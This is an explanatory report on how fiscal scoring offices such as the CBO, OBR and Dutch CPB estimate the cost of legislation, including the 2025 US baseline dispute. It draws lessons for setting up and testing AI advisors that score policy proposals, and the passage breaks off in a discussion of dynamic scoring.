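# What fiscal scoring offices reveal about delegating policy analysis to AI advisors

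## What fiscal scoring offices do and why they are compared with AI advisors

A fiscal scoring office is a public body that estimates how a proposed law, budget or party programme would change government spending, revenue and the deficit. These official estimates, called scores, are its main product. The best-known such office, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) in Washington, opened in 1975. Britain, the Netherlands and Canada have their own offices, with rather different duties. In each country, politicians rely on specialists to answer a question they cannot answer themselves, and the answer affects what they propose and how they vote.

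Officials and legislators can now ask an AI system the same kind of question. An AI advisor is an AI system whose evaluations people use when deciding on proposals. A scorer is any office, outside group or AI system that produces a score. Fifty years of experience with the offices should help anyone who sets up, uses or judges an AI advisor, provided the offices and AI advisors are alike in the ways that matter.

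### Why Congress wanted its own numbers

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to tax and spend, but by the early 1970s the president held most of the budget information. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), in its official history, traces this to a 1921 law that required the president to submit a comprehensive budget every year and created a bureau, now the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), to prepare it. Congress had no equivalent office. Each committee handled its own part of the budget, and nobody in Congress was responsible for the total.

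Philip Joyce (2024), in *The Congressional Budget and Impoundment Control Act at 50*, grants that OMB had a high-quality career staff, but their job was to support the president's policies. Before CBO existed, a sceptical senator had almost no other credible source of figures. Alice Rivlin, CBO's first director, recalled in a speech published as Brookings' *40th Anniversary of the Congressional Budget Office* that members of Congress relied on the executive branch but were "often suspicious of what they were told".

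The grievance became a crisis under President Richard Nixon, who signed spending bills and then refused to spend the money on programmes he opposed, a practice known as impoundment. Congress responded with the Congressional Budget and Impoundment Control Act, which Nixon signed in July 1974, a month before he resigned. The Act limited impoundments, gave each chamber a Budget Committee and set up CBO.

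Accounts differ on how much worry about deficits drove the reform. In *Broken Budgeting* (2025), the Yale law professor Natasha Sarin quotes complaints about deficits from the hearings that preceded the Act, and argues that this origin still narrows what scorers look at. Joyce points out that the original law set no target for the deficit or the size of the budget, which suggests Congress cared more about controlling the budget than about any particular fiscal result.

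The Act gave little guidance on what CBO should look like. Rivlin and a colleague, sharing one room, drew organisation charts and wrote job descriptions while already hiring. Early on, she decided that CBO would estimate costs and lay out options but never tell Congress what to do. The rule still stands, and CBO's *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* (2026) gives the reason: policy choices involve value judgments that the agency "does not and should not make". Rivlin thought the rule had served CBO well, but she did not think good conduct alone explained its survival. In the Brookings speech, she compared CBO with the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised Congress on science and no longer exists, despite its able staff, widely read reports and support in both parties. She reasoned that Congress cannot exercise its budget power without budget numbers but can get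 by, badly, without scientific advice.

CBO works for the committees of Congress. It serves the Budget Committees first, then the committees that handle appropriations and taxes, and it helps individual members when staff have time. The law requires a cost estimate for nearly every bill that a full committee approves. Limiting the requirement to those bills keeps the job manageable. By Joyce's figures, members introduced more than 4,600 bills a year between 1995 and 2009, and committees reported an average of 531.

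CBO's staff of about 270 people published 779 cost estimates in 2025 and had another 270 estimates in preparation at the end of the year (CBO 2026). They also answered thousands of requests for informal help, many of them for preliminary estimates, which CBO keeps confidential until the proposal becomes public. Joyce suspects that cost estimating has the most influence at this stage, because committees often rewrite a bill after learning that it would cost more than they intended. The formal estimate is advisory, and the Budget Committees decide whether a bill breaks a budget rule.

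### Offices with other mandates

For tax bills, the law requires CBO to use estimates from the staff of the Joint Committee on Taxation (JCT), whose members come from both chambers. Congress created the committee in 1926 to investigate inefficiency and fraud at the tax bureau. Sarin notes that its formal mandate has changed little since, even though revenue estimates are now a large part of its work. Scores of big American bills therefore often combine estimates from both CBO and JCT. For the 2022 reconciliation law, JCT estimated the cost of the clean energy tax credits and CBO estimated the cost of the grants.

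Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) was created in 2010. Before then, the Treasury, which the chancellor heads, produced the official forecasts that the public used to judge whether the chancellor was meeting his own fiscal rules. This was a conflict of interest. The OBR now makes those forecasts, scrutinises the government's costings of its measures, and states whether the government is more likely than not to meet its targets. The law forbids it to examine alternative policies, so an opposition party cannot ask it to assess a plan.

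In the Netherlands a party can do that. The Dutch bureau, CPB, is older than CBO. According to CPB, the cabinet founded it in September 1945, with the economist Jan Tinbergen as director. It is part of the economics ministry, and CPB says the minister appoints its director. But a protocol bars ministers from instructing it on research methods or the content of its reports, according to CPB's *How we operate*. Frits Bos, an economist at the bureau, says that being part of government gives it inside information but makes its independence harder to maintain, in fact or in appearance.

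Before parliamentary elections, the CPB costs the programmes of parties that volunteer. Ten took part in the twelfth edition, CPB's *Keuzes in Kaart 2027-2030* (2025). The bureau works from a list of concrete measures that each party submits rather than from its published manifesto. It largely ignores implementation problems, even for reforms that no government could complete in one term, because it wants to show what the parties intend. It therefore warns readers not to treat the results as forecasts. The results are mainly useful for comparing parties.

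Canada's Parliamentary Budget Officer gives Parliament economic and financial analysis and, according to the PBO, is responsible to Parliament and independent of the government. The Parliament of Canada Act also requires the officer to estimate, on request, the cost of any campaign proposal that a party or member is considering. A party can therefore learn what a single promise would cost before deciding whether to make it. The period for these requests opens 120 days before a fixed-date election.

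These mandates require the offices to answer different questions. CBO estimates what proposed legislation would change, the OBR judges whether a government's plans as a whole meet the government's own rules, and the CPB compares rival programmes under common assumptions. An answer to one of these questions can mislead someone who is asking another. For example, a finance minister who used the CPB's election figures to plan next year's budget would be counting on reforms that the tax authority may be unable to carry out in time.

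### A score worked through

Suppose a country spends $10 billion a year on school meals, and current law keeps spending at that level. A new bill would raise it to $12 billion and pay for most of the increase with a new fee on cargo ships.

| | Each year | Over ten years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| School meals without the bill | $10 billion | $100 billion |
| School meals with the bill | $12 billion | $120 billion |
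| Change in spending | +$2 billion | +$20 billion |
| Revenue from the cargo fee | $1.5 billion | $15 billion |
| Change in the deficit | +$0.5 billion | +$5 billion |

The top row is part of the baseline, the projection of spending and revenue without the proposal. The score is the change from the baseline: $20 billion more spending, $15 billion more revenue, and a deficit $5 billion larger. The $120 billion the government would spend on meals is not the score, though an opponent of the bill might quote it. A different baseline would give the same bill a different score. If present law had already raised spending to $12 billion, the meals provision would cost nothing.

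The cargo fee is an offset, a provision that drafters include because its scored savings pay for another provision. If they set the fee high enough to raise $2 billion a year, the bill's effect on the deficit falls to zero and they can say the bill pays for itself.

The ten years are the budget window, the years a score counts. The 1974 Act specified five, but ten is now usual in the United States. If the meals money continued permanently but the fee ended after year ten, the score would stay the same, even though the government would pay an extra $2 billion a year from year eleven with no fee to cover it. CBO may describe such later effects alongside the estimate, but a reader who looks only at the ten-year total will miss them.

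### Where the comparison holds

Legislators could not have produced a CBO score themselves and can do little to check it, and the same is true of an AI advisor's estimate of the same bill. Sarin's example of the Biden administration's plan for universal preschool shows what checking would take. A scorer had to judge which states would join, how many parents would enrol their children, and whether to count the extra time those parents could spend at work. CBO's estimate was $109 billion over ten years. The plan never became law, so that estimate can't be compared with a real result. Even when a law does pass, the baseline is still a projection of what would have happened without it.

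Legislators still rely on such figures. Sarin's explanation is that they trust scorers to be free of spin but do not expect them to be exactly right. If that is correct, the offices' record is directly relevant to AI advisors, because someone who cannot test an estimate has to ask whether its source is biased, be it an agency or software.

The person asking usually has a stake in the answer too, since a bill's sponsors want a low cost estimate and its opponents want a high one. Joyce reports that committees and party leaders increasingly ask CBO questions chosen to get a favourable answer. Users of an AI advisor can try the same thing by rewording their prompts. Committee staff already have confidential exchanges with CBO that look much like a long chatbot session, with staff revising a draft after each preliminary estimate.

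### Where it may break down

Analysts' time is scarce, and many of the offices' rules exist to ration it. For *Charted Choices 2025-2028* (2023), CPB invited only the parties that already held seats, out of 26 that were running. Because the election came early, it also left out measures worth less than €200 million, double the previous threshold. An AI advisor costs little per query, so few lessons from these rules apply to it, and a new party or a junior member could get the same service as a committee chair.

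Scarcity has been useful in one way, however, because it limits how many versions of a bill a sponsor can have scored. With an AI advisor, a sponsor could test thousands of versions and keep the one with the best result. That makes it easier to game the score by changing a proposal so that its score improves more than its real effect does. The risk of gaming is therefore probably greater with AI advisors than the offices' history suggests.

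An AI advisor can also run as many copies, but copies of one model share its mistakes, so a second copy is a much weaker check than a second economist. CBO is also a single scorer and bases its estimates on one set of projections, but several levels of staff review each product, and outside specialists with differing views review its reports. If the government, the opposition and the press all consulted one model, they would depend on a single source for their numbers, much as Congress did before 1974. Private use could cause the opposite problem, because each side would word its own question and get its own figure, and they would lose the common yardstick that makes the Dutch exercise worthwhile.

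Who controls the scorer also matters. Congress put CBO under its own authority so that the president's staff would not be the only ones estimating the president's proposals. The company that trains an AI advisor may have a financial interest in the tax, procurement or technology bills the system evaluates. The CPB's example suggests that a scorer inside an interested organisation can still earn trust, but the CPB has a protocol against ministerial instructions, an outside supervisory committee and, as it describes, a scientific audit every three to five years. A commercial model does not come with equivalent safeguards, so someone has to build them.

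By default, an AI advisor also lacks CBO's restraint about making recommendations. A CBO analyst who is asked how to vote on the school meals bill will decline to say, while a general-purpose chatbot may well offer an opinion unless its developer or operator has prevented it. Bos argues that the CPB's effectiveness depends on a clear line between its role and that of the political parties, but that welfare theory gives little guidance on where to draw it. Designers of AI advisors will face the same difficulty, and it will be harder for them because users can ask in a single sentence what a bill costs and whether to support it.

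The comparison is weakest on motive. CBO's safeguards are designed to influence people. It hires without regard to party, restricts employees' political activity and forbids financial conflicts of interest, and an analyst who shades an estimate risks their career. An AI system has no career to protect, no prospect of a job in the next administration and no legal duty of its own, although the law may bind the company that sells it or the official who relies on it. Any neutrality it shows comes from its training and instructions, and outsiders can learn about that only by testing. They can submit the same bill a thousand times, changing only the sponsor's party, which no office would allow. Lessons from the offices about appointments, fixed terms and political neutrality therefore apply less to the model than to the people who choose it, write its instructions and decide when to replace it.

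## Setting the question: baselines, time limits and what is left out

Whoever writes a scorer's instructions settles a good part of the answer before any estimating begins. Someone has to choose the baseline, the number of years to count and the effects to leave out, and someone has to have the right to change those choices. CBO's conventions are set out in statutes, committee agreements and a list of sixteen guidelines. Few people outside Washington read them, but in 2025 a change to one convention shifted the score of a single law by about $3.8 trillion.

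### What current law means in practice

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) must build its baseline by rules set in the Balanced Budget and Emergency Deficit Control Act of 1985. The result is usually called a current-law baseline, meaning one that assumes laws take effect and expire as written, but the Act requires some exceptions. Representative Ben Cline asked CBO to list them, and its *Answers to Questions for the Record* (2026) attributes to them $3.1 trillion of the deficit projected for 2026–2035, before interest.

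| What CBO must assume | Effect on the ten-year deficit | Largest item |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most expiring programmes continue | +$1.8 trillion | Food assistance, $1.1 trillion |
| The government pays benefits and other entitlements in full, even after a trust fund runs out | +$1.7 trillion | Social Security, $1.4 trillion |
| Expiring excise taxes that feed trust funds continue | −$0.4 trillion | Taxes on fuel, some vehicles and air travel |

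Food assistance has an expiry date in law, but the baseline assumes that Congress will renew it, so a bill that renews it unchanged costs nothing against the baseline. CBO expects the Social Security fund that pays retirement and survivors' benefits to run out in 2033. From then on, the law limits benefits to the programme's income, roughly a quarter less than promised, but CBO must still project full payment. A bill that borrowed to cover the shortfall should therefore show little or no cost.

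A baseline that followed the law to the letter would understate future spending, though. Congress funds defence, the courts and most other direct government activities one year at a time, so legally the money stops when the year ends. The Act requires CBO to assume that this funding continues and grows with inflation. Without that requirement, CBO says, the projected ten-year deficit would be tens of trillions of dollars smaller and a worse guide to future borrowing. CBO also has to use some judgment of its own. When an administration formally proposes a regulation, CBO typically counts half of the expected effect, then all of it once the regulation is final.

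Congress decided long ago that scoring should assume many expiring spending programmes and some expiring excise taxes will continue, but not expiring income tax cuts. CBO softens the effect when a bill renews an expiring programme by typically showing the cost against current law as well as against the baseline, as it did for the 2018 farm bill.

### One law, two baselines

Many of the tax cuts that Congress passed in 2017 were due to end after 2025, and Republicans, who controlled both chambers, wanted to make them permanent. Brookings' *What are budget baselines* puts the cost at $4 trillion between 2025 and 2034, measured against a current-law baseline. Extending the cuts costs nothing against a current-policy baseline, which assumes that expiring policies continue, so only new cuts count as a cost.

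The choice mattered most in the Senate. Republicans held 53 seats and planned to use reconciliation, the procedure that lets a budget bill pass by simple majority. The Byrd rule bars such a bill from increasing deficits in the years after the budget window unless 60 senators vote to waive the rule. Under the usual baseline, Republicans would have had to offset the cuts after 2034 or let them expire again, but a current-policy baseline removed the need for either.

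They prepared for this in April with the year's budget resolution. The Congressional Research Service's *H.Con.Res. 14* (2025) explains that the resolution let the chairman of the Senate Budget Committee adjust budget levels for legislation that used a current-policy tax baseline. For what was to be one tax bill, the resolution also let the House tax committee add up to $4.5 trillion to deficits and its Senate counterpart up to $1.5 trillion. Most of the gap was presumably the extension, which the Senate did not intend to count.

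The chairman, the late Lindsey Graham, also claimed authority under Section 312 of the 1974 Budget Act, which bases the enforcement of budget limits on estimates made by each chamber's Budget Committee. "I have determined that current policy will be the budget baseline regarding taxation," he announced, according to The Hill's *Senate budget blueprint empowers GOP chair*. Legislative Procedure's *GOP Baseline Plan Is Not Going Nuclear* cites another clause that lets the two committees determine all estimates used in scoring points of order, the objections by which a member can block a bill that breaks a budget rule, and concludes that the plan violated no Senate rule. Republican staff also found a precedent from when Democrats held the majority. In 2022 Bernie Sanders, who then chaired the committee, had said that it "makes the call on questions of numbers", as Washington Examiner's *Senate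 spars over Trump agenda budget tactic as Democrats cry ‘hypocrisy’* reported.

The text of the Act supports Graham on who makes the estimates, but it is less clear that the power to estimate a bill's effect includes the power to choose the starting point. Jeff Merkley, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that no chairman had ever created such a baseline for reconciliation. According to people cited by Brookings, the parliamentarian, who advises the Senate on its rules, had been sceptical of the idea in the past. Graham's office maintained that the question was not the parliamentarian's to decide.

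On 28 June the Congressional Budget Office (2025) published an estimate of the Senate text against the baseline that Chairman Graham had asked for. That baseline treated 26 provisions of the 2017 act as already extended, using JCT staff's estimates of the effect. Measured this way, the bill cut deficits by $507.6 billion. The next day CBO scored the same text the usual way, against its own January 2025 baseline, and found that it added nearly $3.3 trillion to deficits (Bloomberg Government, *Tax Bill Would Add $3.3 Trillion to US Deficits, CBO Says*, 2025).

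CBO's director, Phillip Swagel, also answered two questions from Merkley about the bill's finance title, which contained the tax cuts. Swagel (2025) replied in *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance* that the title would add nearly $3.5 trillion to deficits through 2034 and keep increasing them afterwards. In footnotes, he gave the opposite answer to both questions under the chairman's baseline.

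Congress amended the text before passing it, and President Donald Trump signed the law on 4 July. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2025) then estimated that the law would add $3,394 billion to deficits over 2025–2034, with revenue falling by $4,486 billion and spending by $1,091 billion. Against a current-policy baseline, CBO found that the same law would reduce deficits by $366 billion, according to the Washington Examiner's *CBO says ‘big, beautiful bill’ will add $3.4 trillion to deficits* (2025).

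| Ten-year effect on the deficit | Against CBO's January 2025 baseline | Against a current-policy tax baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finance title, Senate text of June | nearly +$3.5 trillion | −$0.3 trillion |
| Whole bill, Senate text of June | nearly +$3.3 trillion | −$0.5 trillion |
| Law as enacted in July | +$3.4 trillion | −$0.4 trillion |

Each row contains a gap of about $3.8 trillion, which is the cost of extensions that are counted as new under one baseline and already assumed under the other. The same staff estimated the same provisions, so the gap doesn't come from a disagreement about how taxpayers would behave or how fast the economy would grow.

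Only one column counted in the Senate. During the closing votes, the presiding officer, Bill Hagerty, ruled that he would sustain a budget objection to the bill only if Graham called the objection valid. Merkley appealed, citing Swagel's letter, and lost by 53 votes to 47, according to The Hill's *Graham claims sole authority to decide if GOP megabill complies*.

On the merits, each side had a reasonable point. Roll Call's *Current policy debate dogs budget reconciliation efforts* (2025) quotes the Senate majority leader, John Thune, denying that the baseline was "some bizarre new gimmick". A household whose tax rate stays the same does not feel it has received a tax cut, and the 1985 Act already treats food assistance the way Republicans wanted to treat taxes. Elizabeth Warren answered with the example of a tenant who renews a lease and expects the second year free because it is only an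 extension.

Warren's comparison points to the main problem, switching from one baseline to the other. If Congress scores a temporary tax cut on current law, the expiry date lowers the estimated cost. If it then scores the renewal on current policy, the renewal appears to cost nothing, and neither estimate includes the cost of the later years. Either baseline would work reasonably well if Congress used it at both stages.

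Manhattan Institute's *A Better Byrd Rule* (2025) proposes using statute to require a current-law baseline and a window of at most ten years. It is not yet clear whether the 2025 approach will become normal in Congress. The Senate's next budget resolution contains no current-policy tax provision (Congressional Research Service, *S.Con.Res. 33*, 2026), but it instructed only the committees responsible for homeland security and the judiciary, so tax cuts were not at issue.

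### Ten years, without interest

The budget window also shaped the 2025 law. Some of its provisions are temporary, and the score counts them only until they expire. Making them permanent would add another $858 billion by 2034, according to American Action Forum's *CBO Estimates the Fiscal Impact of the One Big Beautiful Bill*, which draws on a later CBO letter.

The ten-year window is more a habit of Congress than a limit on what analysts can do. Representative Buddy Carter asked how the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) would handle gene therapies, which cost a lot upfront and may save money for decades. CBO replied that, on request and where practicable, it can look past the window with present-value estimates, which convert future payments and savings into a single sum today. It has published longer-range figures on anti-obesity drugs and cigarette taxes. But someone has to request such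 an estimate, whereas CBO produces the ten-year total automatically.

Ordinary scores also exclude debt service, the interest on whatever a bill causes the government to borrow. National Taxpayers Union's *CBO’s Updated Interactive Tool Highlights the True Cost of Federal Spending* uses the latest version of CBO's online tool to show the effect of including it. An extra $10 billion of spending in 2027 costs about $14 billion over the window once interest is counted, and spending $10 billion more every year from 2027 to 2036 adds about $121 billion to the debt. For the 2025 law, the figure is $3.4 trillion without interest and $4.1 trillion with it.

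Leaving out interest distorts comparisons between bills mainly because bills spend and save at different times. CBO would score a bill that spends $10 billion in 2027 and saves $10 billion in 2036 as costing nothing, although the government would pay nearly $4 billion in interest in the meantime. If every bill spread its money evenly, interest would add a similar proportion to each and the comparison would hardly change. The National Taxpayers Union supports H.R. 991, a bill that would make CBO include debt service in its official estimates.

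### The tax collector's budget

Another exclusion can turn an expected gain into an official cost. CBO expects the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to collect more tax when it has more money for audits and other enforcement. Under scorekeeping guideline 14, scorers don't count that extra revenue if a bill provides the money directly, outside the annual appropriations. But if a bill takes money away, they do count the lost revenue.

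Arnon and Smetters describe the guideline's consequences in *Why are Changes to IRS Funding Always Scored as Increasing the Deficit?*, written for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. They compared CBO's score of a 2023 proposal to cut IRS enforcement funding with its score of the increase in the 2022 reconciliation law. CBO had also calculated what the score of the increase would have been without the guideline.

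| Ten-year effect, billions of dollars | Cut proposed in 2023 | Increase in 2022, official score | Increase in 2022, without the guideline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spending | −25.0 | +79.6 | +79.6 |
| Revenue | −48.8 | 0 | +180.4 |
| Deficit | +23.8 | +79.6 | −100.8 |

Budget scoring counts both a cut to IRS funding and an increase in it as raising the deficit. Suppose that Congress passed the $25 billion cut, then passed a second bill restoring all the money before the cut affected the IRS. The cut would score as a cost of $23.8 billion and the restoration as a cost of $25 billion. Together, the two bills would add $48.8 billion to deficits on paper, even though the agency's funding had not changed.

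The score also depends on the type of bill. Guideline 3 covers annual appropriations, and it excludes any revenue gained or lost from a change in funding for an existing activity. A cut to tax enforcement that scores as a cost under guideline 14 would score as a saving if Congress made it in an appropriations bill.

CBO's estimate of the extra revenue may be wrong, and Arnon and Smetters put the net gain from the 2022 money at $146.6 billion, well above CBO's $100.8 billion. But counting the gain as zero is also an estimate, and neither group of analysts believed it. In *Beyond Dynamic Scoring*, Hall (2024), who directed CBO from 2015 to 2019, explains that the rule was meant to keep Congress from covering definite spending with savings that might never arrive. He accepts that aim but thinks the rule biases Congress against any spending meant to reduce fraud and waste, in health programmes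 as much as in tax.

Congress knows about the problem and often works around it by exempting some money for fighting fraud from its caps on annual spending. Hall considers this a partial fix. An exemption lets Congress spend above the cap but gives it no credit for the money recovered, and the approach requires two separate bills, either of which can fail.

### Who may change the rules

These conventions differ in how hard they are to change. Changing the 1985 Act takes another act of Congress. Changing the scorekeeping guidelines, which Congress first published with a budget law of 1990, requires the two Budget Committees, CBO and the White House budget office all to agree. The 1990 law required the scorers to review the guidelines every year, but Hall recalls no meeting during his four years as director and knows of none since. Changing the tax baseline took one chairman and a majority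 willing to back him.

Smaller instructions attract almost no notice. For the 2025 law, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) and the Budget Committees agreed to count court rulings and administrative actions only up to 10 April of that year, so that analysts could concentrate on the bill. This was a sensible way to save time, and CBO stated the date in its published notes, but it meant that the July estimate left out three months of rulings and actions.

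Power over these conventions is awkwardly distributed. A rule that a former director considers biased has survived for decades because nobody convenes the people who could change it. Yet a choice worth $3.8 trillion changed in a few weeks because the change helped the majority pass a bill. It would be better to make the conventions that decide large questions hard to change in the middle of a bill, and to review the others on a fixed date.

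### Neutral scorers and slanted rules

Sarin thinks the conventions distort individual scores and also bias the whole process against progressive policy, even though nobody inside it intends this. In her view scorers are honest, but their rules focus on short-term deficits, and a process like that can be "neutral in its inputs without being neutral in its outputs". Scorers record an investment in people or in the climate as a cost, because the return comes late or in a form the budget does not register. Politicians then see a large price and a small benefit, and they drop or shrink the proposal.

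Sarin's main example is a fully refundable child tax credit, which pays the full amount even to families who owe too little income tax to use it. The payments start at once, and all of them count toward the score. A child who is five when the credit begins is fifteen when the window ends, and has not yet earned or paid anything that could appear in the score. A longer window would include some of the later tax revenue, but it would still leave out the fall in child poverty, which she regards as the main purpose, because that is not a budget effect. She therefore wants Congress to ask for broader measures alongside the deficit figure, and she helps lead the Budget Lab at Yale, which produces them.

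The mechanism she describes is real, as CBO's own figures on the IRS show. Her claim about its political direction is harder to accept in full. Hall writes for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, and his complaint about anti-fraud spending is essentially the same as hers. Carter, who wanted scores to count the later savings from gene therapy, is a Republican. The rules seem to work against anything that costs money now and pays off later, whoever proposes it. Progressive programmes will suffer more often if they contain more such items, but that depends on the programme. Short windows also hide the later cost of a tax cut that Congress intends to renew.

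The people who built these rules feared that a scorer who accepted one claim of future benefits would find it difficult to refuse the next, because advocates can find such a benefit for almost any proposal. If the score for a child credit includes its beneficiaries' earnings in 2050, the sponsors of a tax cut will want theirs to include the growth they expect from it. In June 2025 the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated that growth from the Senate bill's tax provisions would reduce deficits by $2.1 trillion to $2.3 trillion over a decade, the Washington Examiner reported. Fixed rules also allow Congress to compare this year's bill with last year's, and they give the scorer grounds to refuse a powerful chairman who wants an exception.

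That defence justifies excluding sponsors' claims better than it justifies excluding the scorer's own judgment. CBO's staff estimated the $180 billion of extra tax revenue themselves, and the rule then kept it out of the total. CBO published the excluded revenue as a memo item beside the official score, so that readers could see it but nobody could use it to pay for something else. This seems a fair compromise. A child credit could have the same treatment, with one line for expected poverty and another for tax revenue after year ten. The drawback is that most politicians and journalists will quote the official figure and ignore the rest, which is roughly what Sarin says happens now.

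### An AI advisor's instructions

An AI advisor also has conventions, though often nobody chose them deliberately. Some come from the model's training, some from the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, which the user often can't see), and the rest from how the user words the question.

Two people might ask an AI advisor about the 2025 law. One asks what it will cost to extend the expiring tax cuts, which points towards a current-law baseline and an answer of around $4 trillion. The other asks how much the extension changes the taxes people pay now, which points towards an answer of zero. Both answers can be correct, but unless the system states its baseline, the two users may think they disagree about the economy, and neither may realise that their question implied a choice of baseline.

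Whoever writes an AI advisor's system prompt can choose its baseline, which is much the same power that Graham claimed, but fewer people would see the choice. CBO named his baseline at the top of its estimate, described the 26 provisions in the notes and released an estimate on the other baseline a day later. If a finance ministry told its AI advisor to treat expiring measures as permanent, every official who used it would get lower cost estimates and might never learn why. The operator can prevent this by publishing the system prompt and making the advisor state its baseline, time window and exclusions with every score. The advisor should also provide a second estimate on the other baseline by default.

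On benefits, an AI advisor is likely to err in the opposite direction from CBO, because no rule like guideline 14 restrains it by default. A sponsor who mentions children's future earnings, growth or lower crime may prompt the system to estimate each effect and add it to the total, while an opponent who mentions none of them may get a total that omits them. CBO's memo item is a useful model. The advisor should calculate one figure under rules that users cannot change and report every other effect separately, for supporters and opponents alike.

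A bill costs the same whether the user calls it relief for families or a giveaway, so that wording should not change a model's estimate. The operator has to measure how strongly a particular model reacts to such phrases, and measure again when the model changes. The school meals bill would do for a first test, because it is invented and has no published score that the model could have memorised. The tester states the baseline, the ten-year window and the cargo fee, then varies only the description and the sponsor's party. Each version needs many runs, so that the tester can separate the effect of the words from the model's ordinary variation between runs. The answer should stay at a $5 billion increase in the deficit. Then the tester changes the baseline, so that current law already provides $12 billion a year for meals. The answer should now be a $15 billion reduction, because only the fee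 is new.

This kind of arithmetic is easy compared with scoring a real bill, for which there is no known right answer. The tester can still describe the same bill to the system in friendly and hostile language, under identical conventions, and see whether the estimates differ. A system that gives higher cost estimates when an opponent of the bill asks is unfit to score bills, though one that gives consistent estimates may still be wrong.

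## Producing the estimate and stating how uncertain it is

Once the baseline and the budget window are settled, an analyst has to estimate what a bill would do. The text usually states who may receive a benefit and how much, but not how many people will apply. According to CBO's own description, which Sarin relays, analysts study the text, research its likely effects in a range of sources and with outside experts, quantify those effects and report the result. Most of the uncertainty arises in the research and quantification.

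### From bill text to a number

Section 71301 of the 2025 tax and spending law denies the tax credit for health insurance premiums to several groups of immigrants from 2027, including refugees, asylum seekers and temporary workers. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that this would reduce spending by $69.8 billion over ten years. When Representative Andrew Clyde asked how many people the section would affect, CBO explained in its reply how it had made the estimate.

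| Step | What CBO used or found |
| --- | --- |
| Count the immigrants in the listed groups | Data from the immigration service and the State Department |
| Bring the count up to date | CBO's January 2025 population projections, plus court rulings and administrative actions up to 10 April |
| Keep only those who could otherwise claim the credit | Income limits and other eligibility rules |
| Estimate how many of them would enrol | Lower participation than among similar people born in the United States |
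| Result, yearly average for 2025–2034 | 800,000 fewer person-years of subsidised marketplace insurance and 200,000 fewer in a related state programme |

Over the decade, that is about ten million person-years of coverage, so the score comes to roughly $7,000 per person-year. CBO did not estimate how many individuals would lose the credit, or for how long. It also did not break the total down by immigration status, and it noted that one person can qualify under several statuses.

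The evidence gets weaker further down the table. Government data support the count of immigrants, but the enrolment rate is CBO's judgment, based partly on surveys. In one of them, one in seven adults in immigrant families reported avoiding public benefits in 2018, nine years before the section takes effect.

Other bills leave the scorer to predict what an agency will do, so the score can depend on a rule that nobody has written yet. The 2022 reconciliation law required the health department to negotiate some drug prices for Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, but left much of the design to the department. The Congressional Budget Office had to predict, among other things, how officials would identify the drugs. For such predictions it looks at an administration's public statements, budget proposals and past actions.

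People and companies also react to a policy, and their reactions can offset one another. Clyde asked about people who have subsidised insurance but never use it, some of whom may not know they are enrolled. The government pays for their subsidies, but insurers tend to lower premiums when average claims are low, which makes everyone else's subsidies cheaper. CBO thought the spending on unused insurance was probably larger than the savings from lower premiums, but it had not estimated either.

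Scoring offices do much of the arithmetic for tax proposals with a microsimulation model. The program calculates what each household in a large sample owes under present law and under the proposal, then scales the difference up to the whole population. The Tax Policy Center's *Brief Description of the Tax Model* (2026) describes one that resembles the models at CBO, JCT and the Treasury and covers every year from 2022 to 2037.

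The analyst then combines the parts, and just adding them up often gives the wrong total. Suppose a government taxes $100 of income at 20 percent and collects $20. Cutting the rate to 15 percent would cost $5, and exempting $20 of the income would cost $4. If a bill does both, the government collects 15 percent of $80, which is $12. The bill costs $8, not $9, because the exemption is worth less at the lower rate. In a law with hundreds of provisions, many can interact like this.

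Several levels of CBO staff review the estimate before publication. According to Sarin, scorers at CBO, JCT, the White House and the Treasury also discuss their methods and estimates with one another, and their results seldom differ much. These discussions probably catch mistakes, but they also make agreement between two official scores weaker evidence of accuracy than it would be if the analysts had worked independently.

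### The assumptions behind $109 billion

CBO's 2021 estimate for universal preschool depended on many more guesses than the one for the immigration provision. The White House's *Build Back Better Framework* (2021) promised free places for more than 6 million children and six years of funding. The ten-year score of $109 billion therefore covered only six years of the programme, at about $18 billion a year. That is roughly $3,000 for each of the 6 million children, which would not pay for a full year of preschool.

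CBO must have expected something less than six million federally funded places from the first year. It may have assumed that some states would stay out, that enrolment would build up slowly, or that states would pay part of the cost, but the total alone doesn't show which. The Congressional Research Service's *Universal Preschool in the "Build Back Better Act"* (2021) explains that the money was to support preschool programmes in the states, so the states mattered a great deal.

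Moderate uncertainty about two such assumptions can produce a very wide range of estimates. Suppose, using invented figures, that the states that join contain 50 to 80 percent of eligible children, and that 50 to 70 percent of parents there enrol a child. The programme would then reach 25 to 56 percent of eligible children. The high estimate is more than twice the low one, even though the assumptions behind both are plausible.

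CBO did not have to guess whether politicians would keep the programme going, or for how long, unless someone asked. The White House expected preschool and a companion child-care programme to cost $400 billion together, while CBO estimated that making both permanent would cost $752 billion. *CBO Estimates a Permanent Build Back Better*, from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, put the cost of the same permanent programmes at $665 billion and attributed most differences of this kind to estimating assumptions.

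Some parents would have used free preschool to take a job or work longer hours, and would have paid more tax as a result. Congress has long argued over whether a score should include effects like this when enough people change their behaviour to alter the size of the economy.

### Conventional and dynamic estimates

Official scores are normally conventional estimates, which count how people respond to a policy but hold the size of the economy fixed. A dynamic estimate also includes the policy's effect on the whole economy and the resulting feedback on the budget. *Dynamic Scoring in the Congressional Budget Process* (Lynch and Gravelle, 2022) illustrates the difference with a higher corporate tax rate. Companies might rely more on borrowing, because returns on debt are taxed more lightly than returns on shares, and a conventional estimate subtracts the revenue this would lose. Companies might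 also invest less, but only a dynamic estimate would count the resulting fall in production and taxable income.

During or after a recession, the dynamic effects of a tax cut or extra spending may include higher demand, which puts idle workers and factories to use. Over a longer period, a policy can also change how much people work and save, and therefore how much the economy can produce. Larger deficits reduce how much it can produce, because government borrowing absorbs savings that would otherwise pay for private investment.

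Supporters of dynamic estimates consider them more accurate and argue that holding the economy fixed puts policies meant to encourage work and investment at a disadvantage. Opponents reply that the feedback is too uncertain to rely on, and that assuming no effect on the economy at least treats every bill alike. Lynch and Gravelle note that some published dynamic estimates varied widely with the model and assumptions.

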